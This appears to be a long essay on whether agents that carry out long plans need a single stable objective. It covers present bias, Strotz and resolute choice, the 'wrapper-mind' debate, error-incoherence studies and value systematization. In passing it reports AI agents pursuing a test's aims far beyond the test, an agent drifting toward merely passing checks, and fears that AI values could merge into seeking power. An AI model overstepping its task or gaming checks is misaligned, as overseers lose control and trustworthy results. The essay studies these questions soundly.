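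This is the best case for local consistency, because no step requires the agent to think about the final goal. In June, the official could work from a card that reads "ambulances 12, snowploughs 4" without knowing what the numbers measure. Similarly, the robot in the two rooms needed only a value for each door. Wentworth points out that the final reward enters only at the last step, and the equation for every earlier step is the same whatever the reward is.

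But all the values have to come from the same final reward. Suppose the official judges outcomes by hours of delay prevented when she is at the roads office, and by lives saved everywhere else. In January she builds the depot, expecting to fill it with ambulances. In June, at the roads office, she buys snowploughs instead, because they will prevent at least 30,000 hours of delay and ambulances only 25,000. In December she sends the snowploughs to the hospital streets and saves 4 lives, fewer than half as many as the bridge would have saved. The plan fails because she used a different standard in June, and that also makes her January decision to build the depot a mistake.

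Wentworth compares this kind of failure to a program whose cache contains a wrong entry. He suggests that people pick up such entries from slogans and other ideas that spread easily, then act on them whether or not doing so serves their goals. A wrong entry does no harm if the plan never uses it. The official's June standard, for example, would have done no harm if she had built the bridge.

Her three decisions alone don't prove that she is inconsistent, because a utility function that rates "snowploughs on hospital streets" above everything else fits all of them. To rule that function out, we would need another choice, such as whether she would take that outcome over the bridge if someone offered her both in January. Circular swaps like the professor's would also rule it out. Wentworth shows that no utility function of final outcomes fits such swaps unless it values everything in the circle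 equally.

The Bellman equation also rules out very little if the agent can receive rewards along the way. The value of a state is then the reward for the next step plus the value of the state it leads to. The official's plan fell in value from 12 to 4 when she bought the snowploughs, but the equation still holds if we suppose that she got a reward of 8 from buying them. The discussion below Wentworth's post includes a proof that any table of values satisfies the equation for some set of rewards. This is why he thinks coherence is a substantial requirement only for agents that care about distant outcomes. One commenter objected that this leaves out agents such as Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with integrity all the time. Bob can have a good long plan even though no utility function of his final bank balance describes him.

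### How small distortions grow

The official's two standards are very different, but a slight disagreement between one step and the next can also be expensive. Suppose an agent gives today's costs 1.2 times their real weight, which economists call *present bias*. It has to send a parcel. Sending it costs 10, and storing it costs 1 a day. Sending it today feels like 12. Storing it today and sending it tomorrow feels like 1.2 + 10 = 11.2, so the agent waits. The next day it makes the same comparison and waits again. After 30 days it has paid 30 for storage and still has the parcel.

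Each day is a context with its own consistent ranking. If storage had cost 2 a day, waiting would have felt like a cost of 12.4, and the agent would have sent the parcel at once. So the agent's bias leads it to make only small mistakes, but it can make many of them over a long plan.

The parcel example comes from the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a package for months until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) turned his story into a general model in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*. They represent a task as a network of states, with a cost for each step, and compare the total cost of a biased agent's route to the goal with the lowest possible cost.

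The agent's costs can grow exponentially with the number of states when each delay makes the task more expensive to finish. Suppose storage is free but postage rises by 10% a day. Sending the parcel today feels like 12 and sending it tomorrow feels like 11, so the agent waits, and it makes the same choice every day after that. Postage reaches about 174 after 30 days and about 3,045 after 60.

This result describes the worst case for an agent that must finish eventually and doesn't foresee that it will be just as biased tomorrow. Kleinberg and Oren also prove that in large networks, losses can grow exponentially only if at least a fixed fraction of the network is taken up by a structure like the parcel's, a long chain of states that each have their own way to the goal. A plan with only one way forward doesn't have this risk, however long it is.

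An agent that is free to quit can also waste effort by abandoning a plan partway through. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must finish two projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, but she counts only the current week's effort in full and gives half weight to later effort and to the reward, so passing always feels worth 8. She does nothing in the first week. In the second, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both to the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week, doing both takes 9, which is more than 8, so she drops out. If her teacher had required one project by the end of the second week, she would have passed despite having the same bias.

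### Planning around later choices

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. He proved that people keep to their plans in general only if each extra year of delay multiplies the weight they give a satisfaction by the same discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, 1958 counts 0.9 times as much as 1957, whether we ask in 1956 or in 1957. The parcel's owner breaks this rule because it treats two future days alike until one of them becomes today.

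A stable objective can still give some dates or contexts more weight than others, as long as the weights don't depend on which date or context the agent is in when it compares them. Strotz might look forward to champagne on September 26 more than on other days because it is his birthday. This wouldn't upset his plans, since he can give the date its extra weight months ahead. Plans are upset by weight that a date gains only because it is near. Likewise, the official could give traffic delays more weight in some situations than in others, provided that she used the same weights when she planned for those situations at city hall.

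Strotz describes two strategies for people whose weights do shift. One is to precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. He took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although nine would have let him earn interest. He thought people would precommit more often if uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities didn't give them a reason to keep their options open.

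His other strategy is to look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." Economists call someone who does this a *sophisticated* planner. A sophisticated official would foresee in January that she would buy snowploughs in June. She would therefore expect the depot to save 4 lives and the bridge 9, so she would build the bridge.

Foresight also helps the parcel's owner if it must send the parcel by day 30. On day 29 it would wait, as before. On day 28 it knows this, so waiting means paying for storage twice and then for postage, which feels like 1.2 + 1 + 10 = 12.2. Sending feels like 12, so it would send the parcel on day 28. Working backwards, it would send on any even-numbered day and wait on any odd one, so it sends the parcel on day 2, at a total cost of 11.

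In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove that if an agent gives present costs *b* times their real weight and knows about this bias, its total cost is at most *b* times the lowest possible, however large the network. The parcel owner's total cost could therefore never exceed 12.

The guarantee depends on the agent predicting its own bias accurately or overestimating it. An agent that underestimates its bias, as most people seem to, can do as badly as one that ignores it. Foresight can also make an agent refuse a task when the reward rises. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, an agent will do a task for a reward of 9 or 11, but not for a reward of 10. At 10, the agent foresees that its later self would choose a route that delays the effort but requires more of it overall, so it never starts.

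The guarantee also applies only to costs. When the aim is to collect rewards, a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share of what is available. Suppose a prize is worth 10 today and grows by 10% a day for 30 days, and the agent gives present rewards 1.2 times their real weight. On the second-to-last day, it would take the prize, because waiting would multiply the amount by only 1.1. The day before, it would foresee this and take the prize, since waiting would gain it only one day's growth. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so it takes the 10 on the first day. A naive agent, which expects to be patient later, waits until the second-to-last day and collects about 159.

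The main objection to Strotz's planner is that it gives up plans that would be better by every standard it has. The official gets the bridge through foresight, but a depot with ambulances and paramedics would save three more lives and prevent 5,000 more hours of delay. She rejects that plan only because she can't rely on herself to carry it out.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can rely on itself in such cases. His *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. He notes in *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, that he meant this for agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he required that the agent be able to defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it.

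The official's best plan seems to pass this test. In June she would prefer snowploughs, which prevent 5,000 more hours of delay than ambulances. But if she were someone who would switch to snowploughs in June, she would have foreseen the switch and built the bridge, which prevents only 20,000 hours. So she does better as someone who keeps to the plan, even by the roads office's standard. The argument needs the two standards to overlap in this way. If ambulances prevented only 15,000 hours of delay, she would gain nothing at the roads office by being resolute.

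Critics reply that by June the depot is already there. Whatever she does now, she won't get the bridge, and snowploughs are better by the standard she is using. Strotz had already written that it isn't rational to follow a plan just because it used to be the best one. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows the difficulty clearly. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier held that you should drink it, because people who follow through on such plans do better than people who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports that many philosophers find this impossible to accept.

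This is a serious objection to resolute choice as a theory of rationality, but it matters less to the question of whether an agent without a stable objective could carry out a long plan. An agent that keeps to its plans can do so, whether or not it is rational to keep to them in June.

Michael Bratman, also a philosopher, gives plans a more modest role. On his account, an intention settles what to do, so the agent is under rational pressure to stick to it unless something is wrong with the plan. The agent should also consider how it will see things when the plan is over, and avoid changes to the plan that it will regret.

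Bratman applies this to a puzzle by Warren Quinn about a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He always prefers the next setting, so he ends up in excruciating pain that no fortune could make up for. His preferences never change, but they are circular, so stable preferences are not enough to keep a long plan on course. On Bratman's account, the man should decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 15, and then stop there because he knows he would regret going on.

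Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object that he doesn't need a plan for this. They compare him to someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never makes a difference, and the person only has to stop in time, without having chosen the moment in advance. That seems right when there are many chances to stop. But the official has one decision to make in June, and she can't make up for a mistake by choosing well on other days.

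Bratman's appeal to regret also works less well for the official than for Quinn's man, because what she regrets depends on where she is. She would regret the snowploughs if she ended the year at the clinic, but be pleased with them if she ended it at the roads office. In later work, Bratman suggests that the pressure to keep to a plan may be pressure to change one's current preferences rather than act against them. If so, a plan would give the official something close to a stable objective, at least until the plan was finished.

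None of these methods requires the official to have one ranking of outcomes for everything she does. But something has to carry over from January to June, or she would have no reason in January to expect that the depot will hold ambulances. This could be a shared final reward or a commitment. For example, she could sign an order in January, binding on the roads office until the end of the year, that the depot must hold ambulances. She would then save 12 lives while still judging every other road scheme by hours of delay. She could not, however, use the order to decide what to buy if no ambulances were for sale.

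## Whether an agent that makes many long plans needs one objective

An official can sign an order in January that commits her to one plan, but the order doesn't set the goal of her next plan. If she makes a new plan every year, she could aim to save lives one year and to reduce traffic delays another, and carry out both plans. She could also judge every plan by the same standard. Many writers on AI expect an agent that is good at all kinds of long plans to use one standard for all of them.

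In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) uses the term *wrapper-mind* for an agent whose outermost control loop serves one fixed final goal and decides when to use each of the agent's skills. Nothing inside the loop can change the goal. When the agent plays chess, a routine inside it tries to win, but the outer loop decides whether to play at all. nostalgebraist thinks such an agent would be very hard to make safe, whereas an agent more like a person might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion.

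The argument for expecting wrapper-minds combines ideas from several writers:

1. To finish a long task in a world full of surprises, an agent has to keep returning to the same target after each surprise.
2. Long tasks run through many domains, so the agent has to keep its target as it moves between them.
3. The best design for an agent that can do this with many different tasks, or the design that training most readily finds, is one fixed objective that directs all of its skills.
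4. Therefore, capable agents pursue one objective everywhere.

### Returning to a target

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same thing. He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

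Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each step of a journey knocks a traveller off course by a random amount, typically 1 metre. She can correct her course only if she still knows where she is going. Without corrections, she will typically be 10 metres off after 100 steps. If she removes half of her current error before each step, she will typically be only about 1.2 metres off, however long the journey is.

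The claim that long tasks cross domains comes from Yudkowsky, who calls the ability to plan across domains *cross-domain consequentialism*. In his example, a player makes a chess move to win a game, and so a tournament. The player then uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket to buy milk. Chess has nothing to do with milk, so the player must keep the aim of buying it in mind while thinking about chess.

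Both claims are plausible, but they show only that the agent keeps some target throughout each long task. The conclusion requires that the target be the same in every task. An agent could persistently try to get milk on Monday and just as persistently pursue something unrelated on Tuesday.

Soares expects an AI to end up with a messy collection of targets that happened to go along with success in training. Similarly, humans evolved under selection for passing on their genes, but they want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control. A later review of his essay points out that an agent can pursue a distant goal while also wanting to act with integrity, and can choose integrity when the two conflict. Showing that an agent with many targets would come to pursue only one therefore requires a separate argument.

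### What training favours

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, considers a training process that repeatedly adjusts an agent so that it gets a higher score. In a narrow setting, the agent may not need to represent a goal, just as a calculator can do arithmetic perfectly without one. In a richer setting, a collection of shards might do well enough, because their combined aim is close to what the score rewards.

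But suppose training keeps moving the agent between very different environments, including some unlike anything it has seen. Ruthenis argues that any fixed collection of habits and partial goals will then fail somewhere, so the agent needs something that can work out new habits on the spot and always aim them at the score. He also argues that the agent would come to pursue only the score. Training will sometimes put it in situations where resources are so scarce that spending any on another aim lowers its score, so training will gradually remove its other aims.

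If the city moved the official to a new office every month and scored her on how many lives she saved, the ceilings she learned on the roads and in the clinic would not help her at the harbour. A habit of asking what would save the most lives would be useful wherever she was.

Ruthenis claims that training pushes agents toward becoming wrapper-minds, but that they may stop halfway, as humans did. He expects that the goal they acquire would only resemble the one that the score rewards.

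One critic replied that the argument is nearly circular, because if training produced a capable agent with several goals, Ruthenis could always say that the training hadn't been varied enough. Ruthenis then specified that the environments must be too varied for any set of habits that fits in the agent's memory. The critic agreed that such an agent must be able to generate new habits, but not that the part generating them must control everything else. A collection of shards could use that part as a tool in unfamiliar places and then absorb the new habits.

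Training also can't correct a preference that the agent never tests, because the agent's own choices determine what it learns from. Suppose an agent takes the left branch of a fork a few times early on and is unlucky. It may then always turn right, which lowers its score, and never find out that the left branch is usually better.

Ruthenis and his critic also disagreed about how to describe an agent that has learned to win thousands of different games without being told the rules. In each new game, the agent explores, works out what winning seems to involve, and pursues that. Ruthenis thought this agent has something close to a single goal, which is to win, while his critic thought it has a different goal in each game and need not care about winning in general.

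The critic suggested a way to tell these apart. Eating, resting and running from predators all help an animal pass on its genes. If it discovered that it could clone itself, an animal that wanted to pass on its genes would do so, but one that only wanted food, rest and safety would carry on as before. We could likewise offer the game-playing agent something that would help it win future games but not the current one. This seems a much better test than whether it wins, because both kinds of agent would win.

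Another participant doubted that wrapper-minds would compete well in complicated environments, because searching for the best action takes far more computation than following a learned habit. Ruthenis accepts that explicit search is slow and that habits are often just as good. A wrapper-mind could use habits most of the time, but it would still need to check occasionally that they served its goal.

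Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects that a system that earns high rewards in a wide range of contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes along with it. He thinks this tendency grows with competence in general, not particularly with competence at long tasks. If he is right, making long plans is not the main source of pressure towards a single objective. An agent trained only on very long construction projects might acquire no goal that applied outside construction, while an agent trained on millions of varied short tasks might acquire a goal that applied across contexts.

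### Why a skilled planner would have a fixed goal

In another post, nostalgebraist asked why anyone expects a capable agent to have a fixed outermost goal. People can plan across domains, but their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. Humans became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a fixed goal. Such a goal also seems to contribute little to an agent's capability. An agent can't work out how to win at chess from the goal "maximize paperclips" alone, and someone who is good at chess can use that skill for almost any purpose. An agent that already had a fixed goal would try to protect it, but this doesn't explain how the agent would acquire one.

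Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that goals may start out unstable and become stable because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. He imagines Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human and the werewolf want very different things, so once the human is capable enough, she will try to cure herself or chain the werewolf up. Or the two could agree on a compromise and become a single agent that pursues it. Otherwise, they may waste effort undoing each other's work, with one turning a switch on and the other turning it off.

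This works only if the two sides of Alice care about the same switch. If the human wants a tidy flat and the werewolf wants to run in the woods, they can mostly leave each other alone. Each side must also know about the other and have some way to restrain it. So skill at planning could push an agent towards one goal where its contexts interfere with each other, but it gives much less reason to expect a goal that covers everything. If an AI builds a website for a bakery on Monday and schedules a warehouse's shifts on Tuesday, there may be no switch that matters to both jobs.

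Pope answered, in line with shard theory, that a learning system has many values tied to situations, and that these can even give it reason to acquire a new one. For example, someone who values honesty and kindness may still not know which charity to support. She might adopt a general moral theory to help her choose, but limit its influence over matters her older values already settle. She would handle a new domain by adding to her values, whereas a wrapper-mind would apply the goal it already had.

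Pope nevertheless thinks that if the parts of an agent were rational enough, they would agree on a joint policy that made the agent act as though it had one utility function. He and Bensinger therefore agree that a very capable agent might look like a single maximizer from the outside. But Pope's agent could act this way without an outermost loop, and its utility function would reflect all of its values.

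In reply to nostalgebraist, Vladimir Nesov suggested another way wrapper-minds could arise. Even if the first very capable AIs had no fixed goal, they might build agents that did, because such agents would be best at achieving whatever their makers chose. Turner doubted that wrapper-minds would be best at achieving goals, and asked why an agent would have to be one to make consistent decisions, given that people's values change with time and context. Nesov's argument also leads to a different conclusion, because an agent can build a wrapper-mind without being one itself.

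### Wanting what the prompt asks for

Christiano thinks Soares overstates the link between long tasks and wanting. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system at every step of a long project which action would do the most to bring about X, and follows its advice. Together, they may get X despite many obstacles. But if the engineer asks about Y the next day, the system will be just as helpful. It may just be good at working out what leads to what, while the engineer supplies the goal. By Soares's definition, the engineer and the system together want X. But arguments that AI is dangerous usually concern wants that people can't change by asking a different question.

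Soares had argued earlier that people can't avoid the problem by asking an AI for a complete plan in advance. A biologist who will run ten experiments, each with three possible results, faces 59,049 possible sequences. She can't prepare for all of them, particularly since a surprising result may change how she thinks about the whole subject. Something therefore has to keep reasoning as the results come in.

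A system may work on a long project without having the project's long-term goal itself. One participant in the discussion imagined a system working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The system might only want a good rating for the current hour, while the person keeps the six-month goal in mind. The participant compared this to companies that achieve long-term goals through employees who don't share them. Someone else replied that the employees do want to satisfy their bosses.

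Turner predicted in 2023 that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without having goals that apply across situations. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025, blinded judges would prefer AI novels to randomly chosen novels from a bookstore at least half the time. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most of the goal-directed behaviour to come from *scaffolding*, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to plan, criticize its plan and try again.

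Another participant objected that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is tool-like, although this was the main thing in dispute. Turner suggested asking a group of researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Their ratings might settle a bet, but they would depend on the intuitions that the two sides disagree about.

A defender of Soares replied instead that wanting what a prompt asks for is still wanting. Soares claimed that skill at long tasks goes together with wanting, not with hidden or uncontrollable wanting in particular. Whether people can see and change what an AI wants is a separate question. The defender doubted that doing so would stay as easy as it was in 2023 if developers relied more on reinforcement learning.

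This successfully defends Soares's definition, but it doesn't help the argument for wrapper-minds. An agent that wants X when someone asks for X, and Y when someone asks for Y, doesn't pursue one objective everywhere. To support that argument, one would have to show that the agent wanted the same thing all along, such as to do whatever people ask.

### One objective or a new one each time

Suppose an agent pursues goal g₁ throughout task 1 and goal g₂ throughout task 2. We could say that it has two goals, or that it has one goal, which is to do whatever task it is assigned. We can find out which description is better by asking whether it would sacrifice one task for the other.

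Suppose the agent is working on the bakery's website today (task 1) and knows that tomorrow it will start work on cutting the warehouse's energy use (task 2). It has ten hours of computing time left, which it can use on either task.

| Use of the ten hours | Chance that the website succeeds | Chance that the energy plan succeeds | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend them on the website | 60% | 20% | 0.8 |
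| Save them for the energy plan | 50% | 80% | 1.3 |

If the agent wants to complete as many assigned tasks as possible, it will save the hours for tomorrow. If it only wants a good website today and will only want low energy use tomorrow, it will use them now. Either agent could be excellent at long tasks, because each keeps the same target throughout a task. So we can't tell which kind it is by watching it complete one task after another.

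The two would also behave differently between tasks. An agent that wants to complete as many assignments as possible might persuade people to give it thousands of trivial ones, whereas an agent that takes on the goal of each assignment as it arrives would have no reason to do this.

We can still write a single utility function for the agent that spends all its time on the website, by giving 1 to any outcome that completes the current assignment and 0 to any other. But this function's value depends on the assignment as well as the outcome, so "good website, high energy use" gets 1 today and 0 tomorrow, when the assignment is different. "Do the assigned task" is a fixed rule for choosing goals, but it isn't a *context-invariant objective*, which is a standard for judging outcomes that stays the same in every context.

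However, an objective can depend on what people say and still be a single objective. One reader of nostalgebraist imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips but learns what counts as a paperclip from how people use the word. If people started calling something else a paperclip, it would make that instead. This AI might still give up a few paperclips today for many more tomorrow, and it would do the same in a factory, a bank or a laboratory. Similarly, an agent could treat "people's assignments get done" as an outcome to bring about, and weigh all the assignments against each other.

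Refusing to make the sacrifice doesn't prove that an agent has separate goals. Someone who takes promises seriously may refuse to break one promise even if breaking it would let her keep two others. She follows the same principle everywhere and may care about all three promises. But she isn't trying to maximize the number of promises she keeps, so a forecast that assumes she is will be wrong.

Making the sacrifice doesn't always prove that an agent has one goal, either. If a manager tells the agent to divide its time sensibly between the two projects, dividing it is just a third assignment. The case is more revealing when the agent knows about the energy plan but its instructions for the website don't mention that plan.

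A goal that lasts for only one task can still affect much more than that task. In 2026, AI agents pursued the aims of a test far outside the test itself. An agent could do this without carrying any goal into its next task, since the current task's goal alone can be a reason to seek more computing time or information from elsewhere. Such an agent also may not be as open to persuasion as nostalgebraist hopes. Another reader imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then maximizes staples. Moral arguments wouldn't change this AI's goal, even though the goal isn't fixed.

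### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An agent that pursues the wrong goal steadily should make the same kind of mistake each time. An agent that can't hold on to a goal should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how language models fail. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

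error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For example, suppose two models repeatedly write a piece of code that has to pass four automatic checks. The first always fails only the fourth check. The second fails one check each time, and fails each of the four equally often. Both have an error of 0.25. The first has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each check 75% of the time, so its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625 and its variance is 0.75 · 0.25 = 0.1875. Its error-incoherence is 0.1875/0.25, or 75%.

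Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software problems and questions about safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts still had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning therefore doesn't always make mistakes less consistent, and may sometimes let a model correct itself.

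On easy questions, the mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Both bias and variance fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The networks seem to have learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

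From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, its failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is some evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically produces a well-controlled optimizer. But a model can get better at keeping to a target even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If its error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, its variance falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

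Their tasks also had clear right answers, and they don't think training rewarded the models for anything else. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias may come to dominate as models improve.

Most importantly for the argument about wrapper-minds, error-incoherence compares repeated attempts at the same task. The official would always turn down the $3 million road scheme and always fund the $7 million clinic scheme, so her choices would have no variance. An agent could likewise have an error-incoherence of 0 on every task while pursuing a different objective in each, and an agent with one objective everywhere could pursue it so clumsily that its error-incoherence was high.

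Averaging several attempts is one way to reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first before making another. It has to correct its mistakes as it goes, which fits Soares's claim that long tasks require an agent to keep returning to its target.

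Correction won't help if the agent's goal changes. *Goal drift* is a gradual change in what an agent pursues during a task. If the agent drifts towards something different on each attempt, the drift will add to its variance. But suppose it always starts by trying to repair a program and ends up only trying to pass the checks. Its mistakes will then be consistent, and someone who sees only the results may conclude that it had the wrong goal from the start. To detect the drift, we would have to compare what the agent would give up for a proper repair early in the task with what it would give up later.

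### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their *time horizons*. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR published an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the best models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

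These figures come from test tasks, and progress on ordinary work may be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data on real research tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

The models also do less well when a task requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This might mean that models can follow a clear target for a long time but still need someone else to supply it. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when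 nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good.

Longer time horizons are good evidence that AI systems are getting better at keeping to a target despite obstacles. Soares would expect this of systems that increasingly want things in his sense, but Turner also predicted it of systems without general goals. Researchers can't use time horizons to decide between these views, because each task comes with its own target, and an agent that adopts a new goal for every task can score as well as a wrapper-mind. They could learn more by giving an agent two week-long tasks in a row, with a single computing budget for both, and checking whether it saves any of the budget for the second task without being told to.

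## How context-bound values might merge

An agent that takes up a new goal for every task may not stay that way. Its values might merge if they keep conflicting, or if it starts to think about why it has them. Writers on AI and decision theory have proposed several ways this could happen, which would produce different kinds of agent.

### Noticing the losses

Grace treats coherence arguments as descriptions of incentives. An agent that keeps losing things it values has a reason to reform its preferences, and its designers have a similar reason to make it more coherent. Training that rewards success may have the same effect, and coherent agents may outcompete the rest.

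Grace's example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a more restricted membership than the one it had for $5. If the program likes money and better memberships but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change those weights. This is true even if an observer can fit a utility function to its record by saying it wanted exactly this series of purchases. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

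This is a good answer to the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because it applies coherence to what goes on inside the agent. It also means that some agents have no pressure to change. Grace's example is a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. If it really cares about the day, it is coherent and has nothing to fix. The same is true of the official if she really believes that the clinic owes its patients more. Other people may still want to change such an agent. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have had a red ball for $2 less.

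Grace doesn't know how strong these incentives are. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the incentives can't be overwhelming. But computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution a very long time, and humans may have stayed inconsistent partly because hypocrisy can help a social animal. AI Impacts concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards pursuing goals, in systems that already pursue goals to some degree. To respond to this pressure, an agent must notice its inconsistency, care about it and be able to change. The official, for example, would have to compare the accounts of both offices.

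Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the original. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. That seems right, but the official could stop wasting money by adopting any common ceiling, so avoiding waste gives her no reason to choose one over another. Her choice may depend on where she is when she notices the problem, since $8 million looks best to her at the clinic and $2 million at the roads office.

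### Finding a simpler value

A compromise ceiling would stop the waste, but it wouldn't explain why a life is worth that much. An explanation might come from the process that the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes in *Value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as scientists look for simple theories that fit the data, an agent that systematizes its values looks for simple values that preserve what it already cares about, a requirement Ngo calls *conservatism*.

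Suppose people saved by clinic schemes usually live another 40 years, and people saved by road schemes another 10. The official realizes that both of her ceilings come to $200,000 per year of life. If she adopts this as her value, she can keep both ceilings for typical cases and work out ceilings for new ones. At the harbour, where the people she could save have 20 years left, she should pay up to $4 million each. But for a clinic patient with five years left, she should pay at most $1 million, where before she would have paid up to $8 million. If she can't accept that, she has to add an exception, which makes her value less simple.

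Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. It gives definite answers where those intuitions don't, but some of those answers are hard to accept, so it appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than about keeping their existing values. Milder cases are common. Someone who dislikes many particular harms to nature may become an environmentalist, and a child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements. But people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and Ngo thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do.

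Training could have this effect on a neural network, because it favours simple solutions and changes the network only a little at a time. Ngo worries that an AI that values curiosity, new tools and stockpiles of resources might systematize these into a goal of gaining power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might instead come to want whatever people would have wanted under ideal conditions. He accepts that this is speculative. Simplicity can also make values narrower. An AI that wants resources in general may end up wanting just money if it then trains only where money is the sole resource. Ngo calls this *value concretization*.

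Ruthenis objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with whatever simple principle generates them. The agent could use the principle as a shortcut and occasionally check that doing so still served its original values. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy, but only for their sake. Ruthenis suspected that people who come to care about the economy itself have forgotten why they started.

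Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep. He and Ruthenis discussed someone who cares about one gear in a machine. If the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, there may be no clear line between this gear and another one, but "the gear that moves the piston" still has a clear meaning. Ruthenis thought that a person who switched to the second description would only be discovering what he had valued all along. The official, too, might be either discovering her values or changing them. If she always cared about years of life, paying $8 million for a patient with five years left was a mistake by her own standards. If she didn't, adopting the new rule would mean giving up something she cares about.

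### Following the stronger impulse

Ngo argues that someone with two conflicting moral rules has no proper way to choose between them, and that very capable minds would notice and correct thinking that doesn't make sense. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory and ethics, asked why this needs correcting, since people act on whichever value feels stronger at the time, usually without thinking about it.

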